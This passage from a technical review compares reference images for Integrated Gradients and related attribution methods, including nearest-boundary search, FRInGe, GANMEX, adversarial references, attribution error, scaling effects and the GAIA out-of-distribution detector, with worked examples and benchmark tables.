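Black, noisy and blurred references are made by fixed procedures that do not use the classifier. Researchers have also used the classifier to search for references, as with the feature-visualisation image meant to suppress activations in a network's penultimate layer. Some have searched for an input that the classifier does not clearly assign to any class, and others for a realistic image of another class or an adversarial example.

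### The nearest undecided input

The decision boundary of a two-class model consists of the inputs to which it gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral reference has to lie on this boundary. They add that the reference should lie among the training data, since a network's output elsewhere is unreliable, and that it should be the boundary point closest to the input.

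The last condition keeps the path to the input from crossing the boundary a second time, where different features may matter. In a two-feature example, the gradient along a short path peaked once, near the reference. Along a longer path it peaked twice, and IG added both peaks into the same attribution.

Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, samples the boundary in four steps:

1. Start at a data point and compute the model's probability p for class 1.
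2. Pick a random training example of the class that the model currently considers less likely.
3. Move towards that example by a fraction |p − 0.5| of the distance, multiplied by a factor that can shrink from step to step.
4. Repeat until p is close enough to 0.5.

At p = 0.9, for instance, the point moves 40% of the way towards an example of class 0. If p is then 0.3, it moves 20% of the way towards an example of class 1. The user runs the search many times and keeps the boundary point nearest to the input.

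The published proof that the search halts shows only that a step has zero length when p is exactly 0.5. The search could still loop, which Morasso and colleagues acknowledge can happen with a small pool of examples. The shrinking factor prevents this, but it can also stop the search before it reaches the boundary.

The researchers tested the method on four synthetic datasets. The largest contained 2,500 simulated brain images of 109 by 91 pixels, in which 53 of the 5,290 features carried the class information. Their network reached 97.9% accuracy on this dataset. On the two datasets with only two features, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a program that computes it exactly. Attributions from the nearest reference were all positive, while distant or random references gave both positive and negative attributions. They take this as support for their criterion.

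But the criterion nearly guarantees positive attributions, so they are weak evidence of accuracy. For example, the linear score F = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 is positive for class A and negative for class B. If r is the boundary point nearest to an input x, then xᵢ − rᵢ is proportional to the weight wᵢ. The attribution, wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), is then proportional to wᵢ², which can't be negative. For the input (1, 1), the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.8) and the attributions are (1.8, 0.2). For (0.4, 1), the attributions are (0.18, 0.02).

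The first feature gets nine times as much credit as the second in both cases, as it would for any other input of class A. A black reference would give (3, 1) for the first input and (1.2, 1) for the second, which reflects how much the second feature contributes when the first is weak. In a linear model, attributions computed with the nearest undecided reference therefore describe the classifier and hardly depend on the image. A deep network has a curved boundary, so its maps can differ between images, but they still tend towards positive values.

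Photographs also pose a problem that clusters of points don't, because moving one photograph part of the way towards another produces a double exposure, which doesn't resemble the training data as a reference should. Morasso and colleagues list testing only on synthetic data as a limitation and plan to try biomedical data.

### Maximum entropy as the reference

With a thousand classes, "undecided" could mean a tie between two of them or equal probabilities for all. The corrected black image for VGG19 was meant to produce equal probabilities. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also aims for equal probabilities, but it specifies the reference as a list of probabilities and uses an algorithm to find the image.

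Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, summed over all classes c

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The three-class prediction from the first section, 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, has an entropy of 0.76 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. For ImageNet, the maximum-entropy reference is an image for which the model gives each class a probability of 0.001. This defines "no information" more directly than a colour does.

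FRInGe, short for Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, computes a path between predictions before it changes any pixels. The path runs from the current prediction to one that gives every class the same probability. FRInGe takes the square root of each probability, which makes each prediction a point on a sphere of radius one because the probabilities sum to one. The shortest route between two points on the sphere is an arc. FRInGe divides this arc into equal steps and squares the values to get probabilities again. With two classes at 0.99 and 0.01, the halfway point is about 0.82 and 0.18, whereas a plain average with (0.5, 0.5) would give 0.745 and 0.255.

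The distance along this arc, called the Fisher–Rao distance, reflects how easily data could distinguish two sets of probabilities. A change from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the chance of the other class and is a longer distance than a change from 0.51 to 0.50. Up to a scale factor, the geometry that defines this distance is the only geometry of this kind that stays the same when someone summarises data without losing relevant information.

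FRInGe then has to find images that produce these predictions. For each waypoint on the arc, it does the following:

1. It computes a change to the image that should bring the prediction closer to the waypoint. The calculation penalises large changes and rough, speckled ones.
2. It shortens the change if the prediction or the pixels would otherwise move too far at once.
3. It multiplies each pixel's change by the average of its gradients before and after the step, and adds the product to that pixel's total.

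At the end, the method reverses the signs of the attributions because the path ran from the photograph to the reference. The last image on the path serves as the reference, so by completeness the attributions should sum to the photograph's class logit minus that image's logit for the same class.

The last image may not reach equal probabilities. With no cap on how far the pixels could move, the final predictions were about as spread out as an even division among 860 of the 1,000 classes on ResNet-18, but only about 90 on ResNet-50. The main experiments used a cap, which tended to leave the final prediction further from equal probabilities. On ResNet-50 with the cap, the attributions missed their required total by 42% on average, compared with 1% on ResNet-18.

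Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on 1,001 ImageNet images and six networks. Besides Insertion and Deletion, they used magnitude-aligned versions of both tests, which also check whether the amount of attribution restored or removed matches the change in the network's confidence. The table shows part of the results for ResNet-18.

| Method | Aligned Insertion (higher is better) | Aligned Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
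|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.443 | 0.359 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| Blur IG | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| FRInGe without smoothing | 0.399 | 0.330 | 0.347 | 0.207 |
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.264 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.601 | 0.259 | 0.541 | 0.095 |

FRInGe beat all ten methods on aligned Insertion for five of the six networks. Among those ten, Blur IG scored best on ordinary Insertion and Deletion, perhaps because those tests replaced pixels with blurred content. The researchers tuned FRInGe on some of the same images, though not on the aligned scores. FRInGe took 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps, and it took 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18.

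The version without smoothing kept the maximum-entropy target and the Fisher–Rao path, with its settings tuned separately, but did worse than plain IG on three of the four measures. The gain therefore depends heavily on the penalties for rough changes, which have nothing to do with entropy. In one example without the penalties or the Fisher–Rao geometry, the entropy rose substantially while the image stayed visually close to the original. So an image can leave the network undecided and still look like an ordinary photograph of the object.

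FRInGe-B, a faster variant, groups all the other classes together and aims for a probability of 0.001 for the explained class and 0.999 for the rest combined. An image can meet this target even if the network confidently assigns it to one of the other classes. FRInGe-B still did better than FRInGe on Insertion, Deletion and aligned Deletion for five of the six networks, so the reference doesn't seem to be useful because it leaves the network undecided among the remaining classes.

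### Realistic images of another class

Martino and Tschiatschek note that their target could also favour one chosen class. The attributions would then explain something narrower, such as why the model chose "apple" rather than "orange". Roundness, for example, helps distinguish an apple from a banana but not from an orange.

Shih and colleagues point out that subtracting the orange score from the apple score isn't enough to explain why a model chose "apple" rather than "orange". The reference has to be an orange. If it is a black image instead, the probability of "orange" may stay near zero along the whole path to the apple. Its gradients then contribute almost nothing, and the map for the difference looks like the map for "apple" alone.

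Their method, GANMEX, looks for the nearest realistic image that the classifier assigns to the other class. If x is the photograph and b the other class, the reference is

r* = the r that minimises ‖x − r‖ − log R(r) − log S_b(r)

Here R(r) is the probability that r is a realistic image, and S_b(r) is the classifier's probability for class b. The first term keeps r close to the photograph, the second keeps it realistic, and the third leads the classifier to assign it to class b.

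GANMEX makes its reference images realistic by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two improve by training against each other. GANMEX adapts StarGAN, a GAN that translates images from one class to another. StarGAN normally trains its own classifier to check whether the result belongs to the new class, but Shih and colleagues replace it with the classifier they want to explain. They also add a penalty for differences from the original photograph. Training took 5 to 24 hours on one graphics processor, and generating each reference then took 9 to 96 milliseconds.

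To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, GANMEX keeps the left side of the 0, erases its top right corner and closes the lower loop. IG then highlights only the strokes that changed. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a photograph to its GANMEX reference was 6.9, compared with 10.5 to the nearest training image of the other class and 29.0 to an image whose pixels are all zero.

A test with a known answer used pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Each of the four combinations was a class. If two classes share the bedroom but differ in the object, the attributions should fall on the object. The table shows the average attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better.

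| Reference for IG | Objects differ | Scenes differ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

GANMEX did best in every column, but when the scenes differed, its attributions were still slightly denser on the unchanged object than on the scene. It did less well on other tests. On street-view house numbers, GANMEX scored 0.270 and random images of the other class scored 0.548 on a measure of how well each pixel's attribution matches the effect of changing that pixel alone.

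An explanation can also reflect the generator more than the classifier. Shih and colleagues trained a second GAN with StarGAN's usual discriminator instead of the classifier, and it produced references similar to GANMEX's. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, GANMEX's references and maps changed but the second GAN's barely did, so the second GAN's explanations came mostly from its generator. Another experiment used digits in random colours. Without the penalty for differences from the input, the generator sometimes changed a digit's colour as well as its shape, although colour had nothing to do with the class.

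Latent-space IG, from a medical method called MedXGAN, uses a generator for the path as well as for the reference. The generator represents each image as a short list of numbers, the latent code. Moving gradually from one code to another produces a series of realistic images instead of double exposures. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, give the attribution as

LIGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂xᵢ, summed over the m images on the path

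This formula loses completeness because pixel values no longer change at a constant rate. Suppose the score is x² for a single pixel x that goes from 0 to 1 and equals t² at time t. The average gradient is 2/3, so the formula gives 0.67 although the score rises by 1. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's change in that step, as Blur IG does, would restore the correct total.

Sobieski and Biecek extend the method to classifiers for which only the outputs are available. They use a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that stores most of an image's meaning in a code, typically of 512 numbers. They make random changes to the code of one photograph, record how the classifier responds, and train a small network to predict the response. The gradient of this network gives a direction in which to move the code. Moving codes in a direction found from a single face changed the classifier's decision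 about age for 96.0% of test faces, and about smiling for 97.5%. For five findings in chest X-rays, the share ranged from 74.7% to 91.4%.

To compute attributions, the researchers move the latent code until the score is near zero and estimate each gradient by dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel. But all the pixels change at once, so this ratio doesn't isolate any one pixel's effect. If a pixel changes by the same amount at every step, the formula gives it the entire change in the score, whether or not the classifier uses it. On a straight path from black, every pixel that isn't black would get the same attribution, which probably explains why they found the map from a black reference meaningless. On the latent path, attributions differ because pixels change at different times, and this timing is only an indirect sign of importance.

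One of their examples also shows that a generator may make unintended changes. The reference for a smiling woman differs from the photograph around the mouth, as intended, but also in the hair clip, eyes and nose. The attribution map gave almost all the credit to the teeth and the tip of the nose, and the researchers present this as a way to filter out irrelevant changes. Given how the formula works, the example is weak evidence that the classifier ignored the hair clip. With true gradients, IG would also give some credit to any accidental change the classifier responded to even slightly.

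By design, these references hide whatever two classes have in common. The map for "apple and not orange" should leave out the round shape, so it can't explain "apple" in general. Shih and colleagues say that how to use GANMEX to explain a class in general, when there are many classes, is still an open question.

### Adversarial examples

GANMEX needs a generator to keep its references realistic. Without one, the nearest image that the model assigns to another class is usually an adversarial example, which still looks like the original class to a person. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which Pan, Li and Zhu introduced in 2021, adds up gradients along the path that an attack takes from the photograph to such an example. S&I, an out-of-distribution detector, also builds on adversarial attribution.

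*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a black reference image is an arbitrary choice and poorly suited to anything harder than handwritten digits. If the reference is meant to change the prediction, the paper argues, then explaining the prediction amounts to finding the features that would change it, and an adversarial attack finds them directly. The network determines the resulting reference, so nobody has to choose a colour to represent "nothing". The reference also keeps nearly all of the photograph, because the attack limits how much each pixel can change.

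A basic attack repeats one step. It computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The attribution of a pixel is the sum, over all steps, of its movement times its gradient:

Aᵢ = Σ αsᵢ × gᵢ = α × Σ |gᵢ|

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at that step and sᵢ is its sign. The product is never negative, so the basic version, like the nearest undecided reference, can't show evidence against the class. It can assign attribution to pixels of any colour, since black and white pixels change as much as grey ones (unless they are already at the end of the valid range). But the attributions largely ignore how much of each feature the photograph contains. In the linear example, moving both features by 0.6 turns (1, 1) into (0.4, 0.4), which belongs to class B. The attributions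 for the class score are (1.8, 0.6), and any other input would give the same ratio of three to one. A change of 0.6 is large, but a photograph has about 150,000 values, so changing each one very little can be enough to change the class.

Zhu and colleagues' method, AttEXplore++, uses attacks that tend to fool other networks too. They reason that such attacks cross more general boundaries and depend less on the quirks of one network. They compared nine attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and used the best ones in the final method. The table shows Insertion (higher is better), then Deletion (lower is better).

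| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.227 / 0.027 | 0.112 / 0.023 | 0.069 / 0.016 | 0.530 / 0.172 | 0.346 / 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.293 / 0.021 | 0.233 / 0.018 | 0.141 / 0.013 | 0.643 / 0.112 | 0.428 / 0.035 |
| AGI | 0.423 / 0.042 | 0.379 / 0.045 | 0.273 / 0.031 | 0.608 / 0.166 | 0.425 / 0.069 |
| AttEXplore++ | 0.534 / 0.050 | 0.438 / 0.035 | 0.349 / 0.024 | 0.637 / 0.175 | 0.498 / 0.080 |

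AttEXplore++ scored better than IG on Insertion but worse on Deletion for all five networks. SmoothGrad, which has no reference, did better than AttEXplore++ on Deletion for all five and on both tests for MaxViT-T. Zhu and colleagues consider Insertion the more important test, because a method can score well on Deletion through changes that merely confuse the network. But *Back to the Baseline* traced most of the Insertion score to images unlike the training data, so the overall comparison is inconclusive. Choosing the attack for each network by these same scores also favours AttEXplore++.

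Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the altered microscope photograph because a reference should carry no signal of its own. AGI would alter the elephant photograph itself, so no traces of a microscope could appear in the map. But the whole elephant would remain visible, and the score for "elephant" would be low because the attack had added a faint pattern that outweighs the animal. The attributions would divide a large drop in the score among tiny changes in brightness, showing where the network is fragile. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that AGI may concentrate on sensitivity to small perturbations and neglect important features of normal images.

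The network does not fully determine the reference, because the user chooses the attack, the number of steps and the limit on each pixel's movement. On MaxViT-T, the Insertion score ranged from 0.396 to 0.636 depending on the attack, although three random seeds gave similar results for most attacks. The best attack for Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 uses IG to decide which way to move the pixels, and IG itself needs a reference, so the user must still choose one. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) addresses path methods' dependence on their reference by sampling many references from the neighbourhood of the image. This makes the result less dependent on any single bad reference, but the user must still define the neighbourhood.

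### Judging a method by its attribution error

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that an explanation means little until its reference is explicit. They show that gradient times input is IG with a zero reference and a single step that takes the gradient at the image. Taking the gradient at the reference instead gives the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the reference.

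Some heatmap methods, such as LayerCAM for classifiers and ODAM for object detectors, multiply gradients by features in a hidden layer. Their implied reference sets all of these features to zero, and Cui and Fan object that no clear and unique input image corresponds to it. They instead run a black image through the first part of the network and use the resulting features as the reference. Integrated gradients (IG) between these features and those of the photograph then explains the difference between the network's outputs for the two images.

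They drop the advice that the reference should score near zero. DETR, an object detector, still reports boxes and class scores for a black image, and box coordinates needn't be near zero. They say the user may choose any image, as long as the explanation covers only the difference from it. For ordinary use they recommend an image of zeros, arguing that people and models both measure brightness from zero. This doesn't hold for a network with normalised inputs, where black is not zero.

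Cui and Fan would judge methods by their attribution error:

error = |Σ Aᵢ − (F(x) − F(r))|

The completeness check from earlier is now the main measure of quality. On 1,194 photographs, the average error for DETR's class probability was 0.983 with ODAM. IG with a black reference image had an error of 0.271 when it used features from the first part of the network and 0.029 with features closer to the output. On VGG with 5,000 ImageNet images, LayerCAM's error in the earliest layers was 287.7, largely because it discards negative gradients. Keeping them reduced the error to 9.3, and IG with 256 steps reduced it to 0.18. Cui and Fan acknowledge that methods with different references are not strictly comparable.

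For the same reason, we can't use attribution error to choose between undecided inputs, images of another class and adversarial examples as reference images. In the linear example, for instance, the input is (1, 1), with a score of 2, and we assume the realistic image of class B differs from it only in the first feature.

| Reference | Score at the reference | Attributions | Required total | Error |
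|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | −2 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Nearest undecided input (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | (1.8, 0.2) | 2 | 0 |
| Realistic image of class B (0.2, 1) | −0.4 | (2.4, 0) | 2.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial example (0.4, 0.4) | −0.4 | (1.8, 0.6) | 2.4 | 0 |

All four maps are exact, but they differ on whether the second feature matters at all. In a deep network the errors would differ, mainly because some paths are harder to integrate, and using more steps would reduce those errors. Using the photograph itself as the reference would also give no error, but every attribution in the map would be zero.

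The measure is more useful for finding mistakes within a method. It would expose the latent-space formula that ignores the speed of each pixel, and the black-box version that can give the whole change in the score to many pixels at once. It also shows that FRInGe's maps for ResNet-50 need more accurate integration before anyone interprets them.

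## How the choice changes with the scale of the task and the model

Researchers sometimes accept a black reference for small problems and reject it for large ones. But "scale" can mean the complexity of the images, their resolution, the network's architecture or its number of parameters. Moving from MNIST to ImageNet usually changes all four, so it is hard to tell which one matters. It is also hard to tell why one version of the detector GAIA does best on CIFAR and another on ImageNet, because those benchmarks differ in more than image complexity.

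### Image complexity

In MNIST, the background is black, so blacking out a stroke leaves ordinary background, and fading a digit towards black produces a fainter digit. A completely black image is still not a training example, because every MNIST image contains a digit. In an ImageNet photograph, black may be a cat's fur, the shadow beside it or the night sky, so the same pixel value can be evidence for the class in one place and irrelevant in another.

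Zhu and colleagues claim that the choice of reference matters more for complex tasks than for MNIST, citing the earlier paper on AGI. Their own experiments use only ImageNet, so they don't test this claim. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), repeats the warning about black objects, which follows from the IG formula alone.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, come closer to testing this. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches, replace one patch at a time with zeros, and record how far the class logit falls. The score is the rank correlation between these falls and the attribution in each patch. Before this, they fine-tune the network on images with one random patch replaced, so that such images are no longer out of distribution. For comparison, they use FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated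 birds whose parts can be deleted one by one. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Images | IG, zeros | IG, uniform noise | RISE, zeros | RISE, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| ImageNet | 0.196 | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.065 |

For IG, a zero reference did better than noise on the synthetic birds but worse on the ImageNet photographs, even though the ImageNet test replaced patches with zeros and so should have favoured it. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that the best reference depends on the dataset. But RISE did better with zeros on both datasets, and the two tests delete different things. On ImageNet, the zero reference is also the average colour, because the researchers set it after normalisation, although they sometimes call it black.

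Black may be an unsafe replacement for removed regions even in medical scans with black backgrounds. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans, some of which already contain black patches. In one example, they blacked out irrelevant regions and the prediction changed from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. This is an example of missingness bias, a distortion caused by how part of an image is removed rather than by the loss of its content.

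Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after removing patches at random. This can overstate the bias in medical images, because "healthy" is a reasonable prediction once the tumour has been removed from the image. However, predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when they kept the central patches, where tumours are most likely. They say nobody knows how the bias depends on the variety of the images or on the architecture.

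### Resolution

The effect of a noise or blur reference depends on the image's resolution, unlike that of a constant colour. One pixel of a 32-pixel-wide image covers the same part of the scene as a 7-by-7 block in a 224-pixel-wide one. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 per pixel, but the average of 49 such pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.04. At the higher resolution, noise is therefore much closer to flat grey for any part of the network that responds to whole blocks.

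A blur width of 10 pixels is nearly a third the width of a CIFAR image but less than a twentieth the width of a typical ImageNet input. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise many of the objects in ImageNet photographs after applying a blur of this width. Users who apply the same blurred reference method to another dataset need to rescale the blur to the image size.

Jain and colleagues also enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and fine-tuned their ImageNet networks on them, which made the task simpler while keeping the input size and architecture the same. The convolutional network's predictions still changed quickly as random patches turned black, so having ten classes instead of a thousand did not remove the problem. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, because enlarging an image adds no detail.

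On ImageNet, the bias appeared with every size of removed patch from 14 to 56 pixels wide but was weaker for very large patches. Removing half of a photograph takes 98 squares that are 16 pixels wide but only eight that are 56 pixels wide, and fewer squares make less of an artificial pattern.

A vision transformer's patches can also limit the map's resolution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) maps how training images influence a prediction, and its maps from a transformer with 16-pixel patches showed a grid, often with nearly uniform values inside each square.

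### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with a small vision transformer, ViT-S (22 million), on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels either in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. They painted the patches black for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer, where the remaining tokens kept their position information.

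With half the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which reasonably describe a picture covered in black squares. The ResNet often changed its prediction even when the least salient patches were masked first, and with a quarter of the image masked, its new predictions had little to do with the original object. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when one changed, it was usually to a related class.

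The same bias affected LIME explanations, which are made by removing random sets of regions and fitting a linear model to the network's responses. The researchers computed LIME maps with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, the maps for different colours agreed barely more than random maps did. Removing the regions ranked highest by random maps changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing those ranked highest by its LIME maps. Dropping tokens requires no replacement colour, so it removes this source of disagreement.

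This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so the researchers also painted patches black for the transformer. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than with dropped tokens. A ResNet trained with half its patches blacked out also lost much of the bias. This fits Blücher and colleagues' earlier finding that a ResNet trained on heavily altered images could ignore plain patches.

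Dropping tokens doesn't always remove the bias. When Sridhar and colleagues made attention in their medical transformer ignore the removed patches, the bias measure on one of their three image collections fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. Filling the patches with the mean colour reduced it to 0.097. A linear correction of the logits reduced it to 0.009, but a low value was likely because they had fitted that correction to restore the original predictions.

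### Why dropping tokens doesn't give IG a path

Token dropping suits methods that compare a network's output with and without a region. Suppose a transformer's logit for "dog" is 1 with no patches, 3 with patch A alone, 2 with patch B alone and 6 with both. Adding A raises the logit by 2 if A is added first and by 4 if it is added second, an average of 3. The average for B is 2, and the two averages add up to the full rise of 5.

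IG would need the logit and its gradient when half of A is present, but a token can only be kept or dropped. For the same reason, Jain and colleagues could not use dropped tokens with another explanation method, which learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 by backpropagation.

Fading the pixels to black gives a continuous path but doesn't remove the patch. A vision transformer maps pixels to tokens linearly, so each token moves in a straight line towards the token for a black patch. That token still takes part in attention, and the user still has to choose a colour.

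Another option is to multiply each patch's weight in the attention calculation by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, where 0 is equivalent to dropping the patch's token. This path is continuous, but it yields attributions only for whole patches, and an ordinary transformer has never been trained with partly weighted patches.

Some language models have a learned placeholder for missing content. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies IG to a model trained to fill in masked words, using the mask token's embedding (its list of numbers) as the reference. Both ends of the path occur in training, but the blends between the mask and a real word do not, although the paper describes the path as one of states the model was trained on. Vision transformers that learn to fill in hidden patches could offer a similar reference if later training as a classifier doesn't change how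 they respond to the placeholder.

### Large transformers and vision-language models

Myana and colleagues made the widest recent comparison of references on a modern transformer. They used their entropy-regularised method to test twelve references, including black, on the vision transformer EVA-02 and on ResNet101. The table shows Insertion and the overlap between the attribution map and the object's outline (higher is better for both).

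| Reference | EVA-02, Insertion | EVA-02, overlap | ResNet101, Insertion | ResNet101, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| Channel means | 0.591 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.097 | 0.478 | 0.154 |

On EVA-02, noise improved Insertion but reduced the overlap by 31% for uniform noise and 76% for Gaussian. On ResNet101, it lowered Insertion and barely changed the overlap. A reference chosen on one network may therefore do badly on another. The two networks differ in more than architecture, so the table can't show which difference matters. The similar results for black and the channel means don't carry over to plain IG, because plain IG multiplies by the difference between pixel and reference and the method tested here doesn't.

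Hesse and colleagues found that on the transformer ViT-B/16, plain IG with uniform noise as the reference tied for the best score with a method designed for transformers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead replaces patches with those of a counterfactual image that is class-neutral to within 0.01 logits. It tests this on a single photograph of a dog and a cat.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, need a reference for the text as well as the image. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses a black image and replaces the user's words with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, but leaves the template around the question unchanged. It takes eight steps along the path, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary for most networks. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models,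 gives a masked or zero embedding as examples of a reference. It found IG the most reliable of the attribution methods it tried, but that comparison did not test different references.

These habits conflict with the argument in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary language models, which predict one word after another, never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The black image may have the same problem, since the image encoder turns it into tokens that may well represent "a dark picture" in the language model.

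The attributions also depend on whether the user replaces the text and the image together. Suppose the score is t × v, where t is 1 if the question is present and v is 1 if the image is, so the answer requires both. With a reference of (0, 0), IG gives each of them 0.5. If the reference keeps the question and removes only the image, IG gives the image 1 and the question 0. Both maps are complete, but only the second measures how much the image contributed to the answer to this question.

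### Number of parameters

No published study appears to compare references across several sizes of one model family while holding everything else fixed. The closest evidence is about how networks respond to a replaced patch. Hesse and colleagues replaced the most damaging of the 16 patches in each image with the average colour, and measured accuracy before and after fine-tuning on such images.

| Network | Accuracy on intact images | Worst patch replaced | Worst patch replaced, after fine-tuning | Gain, in percentage points |
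|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.9% | 54.0% | 12.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 46.9% | 57.5% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 57.9% | 64.6% | 6.6 |

The gain from fine-tuning roughly measures how much harm came from the patch being unfamiliar, since fine-tuning can't restore the content the patch covers. The gain fell only slightly from the smallest ResNet to the largest, and was much lower for the transformer. This suggests that size alone does little to make a grey patch neutral, though the deeper ResNets are also more accurate.

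In the same study, quality scores for attribution maps fell as the ResNets became deeper, and most also fell when a ResNet-50 became wider. IG with uniform noise tended to be the best method on the networks with the lowest scores, while Grad-CAM and a close relative did better on the others. This suggests that noise may be a better choice for larger networks, but the pattern comes from a mixture of architectures.

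*LibraGrad* (2024) tests attribution methods on four sizes of vision transformer by deleting the most influential parts of the image first. IG scored 57.1 on ViT-Tiny and 35.9 on ViT-Large, where higher is better. The score for random maps also fell, from 40.5 to 29.5, so IG's lead over chance shrank from 16.6 to 6.4 points. The maps may have got worse, or larger networks may cope better with deletion. The comparison doesn't vary IG's reference, so it can't show whether a different one would have reduced the drop.

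A direct experiment would train four sizes of one vision transformer on the same images, with the same patch size, resolution and augmentation, and would use several random seeds for each size. It would compute IG maps of the class logit from black, the mean colour, noise and training images, with enough steps for completeness to hold equally well at every size. The single-patch test of Hesse and colleagues would suit this comparison because it depends on the ranking of patches, not on each network's confidence. Repeating the test with several replacements for the patch would avoid favouring the reference that matches any one replacement.

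The experiment should test whether the gap between references changes as the networks grow. Kim and Lee report such a gap for plain IG on a ResNet18, but they give no figure for a larger ResNet. Larger networks are usually more accurate, so the experiment should also compare partly trained large networks with fully trained small ones of equal accuracy. If the gap still changed with size at equal accuracy, and by more than it varied between seeds, the number of parameters would matter independently of accuracy.

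## The zero reference in out-of-distribution detection

A classifier assigns a class to any image, and an attribution method produces a map for that class. *GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined these maps for images that belong to none of the network's classes. For a photograph of a junco, a bird that is one of the ImageNet classes, the map highlighted the bird. For an image of an unknown class from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the map was scattered and meaningless. The supplement shows a similar contrast in the deeper layers of a VGG16 network, while maps from the early layers traced fine detail in both kinds of image. These are a few chosen pictures, but they gave the researchers the idea of using disorder in the map as a sign that an image belongs to none of the known classes.

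GAIA (Gradient Abnormality Inspection and Aggregation) condenses the gradients used to compute an attribution map into one score per image, with a higher score for a more unusual image. It doesn't draw or evaluate the map itself. GAIA-Z counts how many gradients are exactly zero, and GAIA-A averages the gradients in each channel. Neither version requires retraining the model, and neither uses training images or out-of-distribution examples.

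### GAIA-Z: counting zeros

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of grids, called channels, with one grid for each of its filters. A backward pass gives the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to every value in every grid. Chen and colleagues found that far fewer of these gradients are exactly zero for OOD images than for ID images, especially in deeper layers. They call this "zero-deflation". GAIA-Z measures it in two steps:

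density of a channel = number of positions with a non-zero gradient / number of positions

score = √(sum of the squared densities of all channels in all layers used)

Suppose a layer has two channels of 4 by 4 values. An unfamiliar image produces 12 non-zero gradients in one channel and 14 in the other, so the densities are 0.75 and 0.875 and the score is √(0.75² + 0.875²), or about 1.15. A familiar image produces 4 and 6, which gives densities of 0.25 and 0.375 and a score of about 0.45. Any threshold between the two scores would separate the images. The size of a non-zero gradient makes no difference, so 0.0001 counts as much as 10.

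Squaring gives large values more weight than a plain sum would. With one channel at 0.9 and ten at 0.1, the ten small channels make up 53% of the plain sum but only 11% of the sum of squares. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of combining the channels on all three of their benchmarks, and summing the squares did best. They reason that a plain sum lets many small values from early layers outweigh the extreme values in deep ones.

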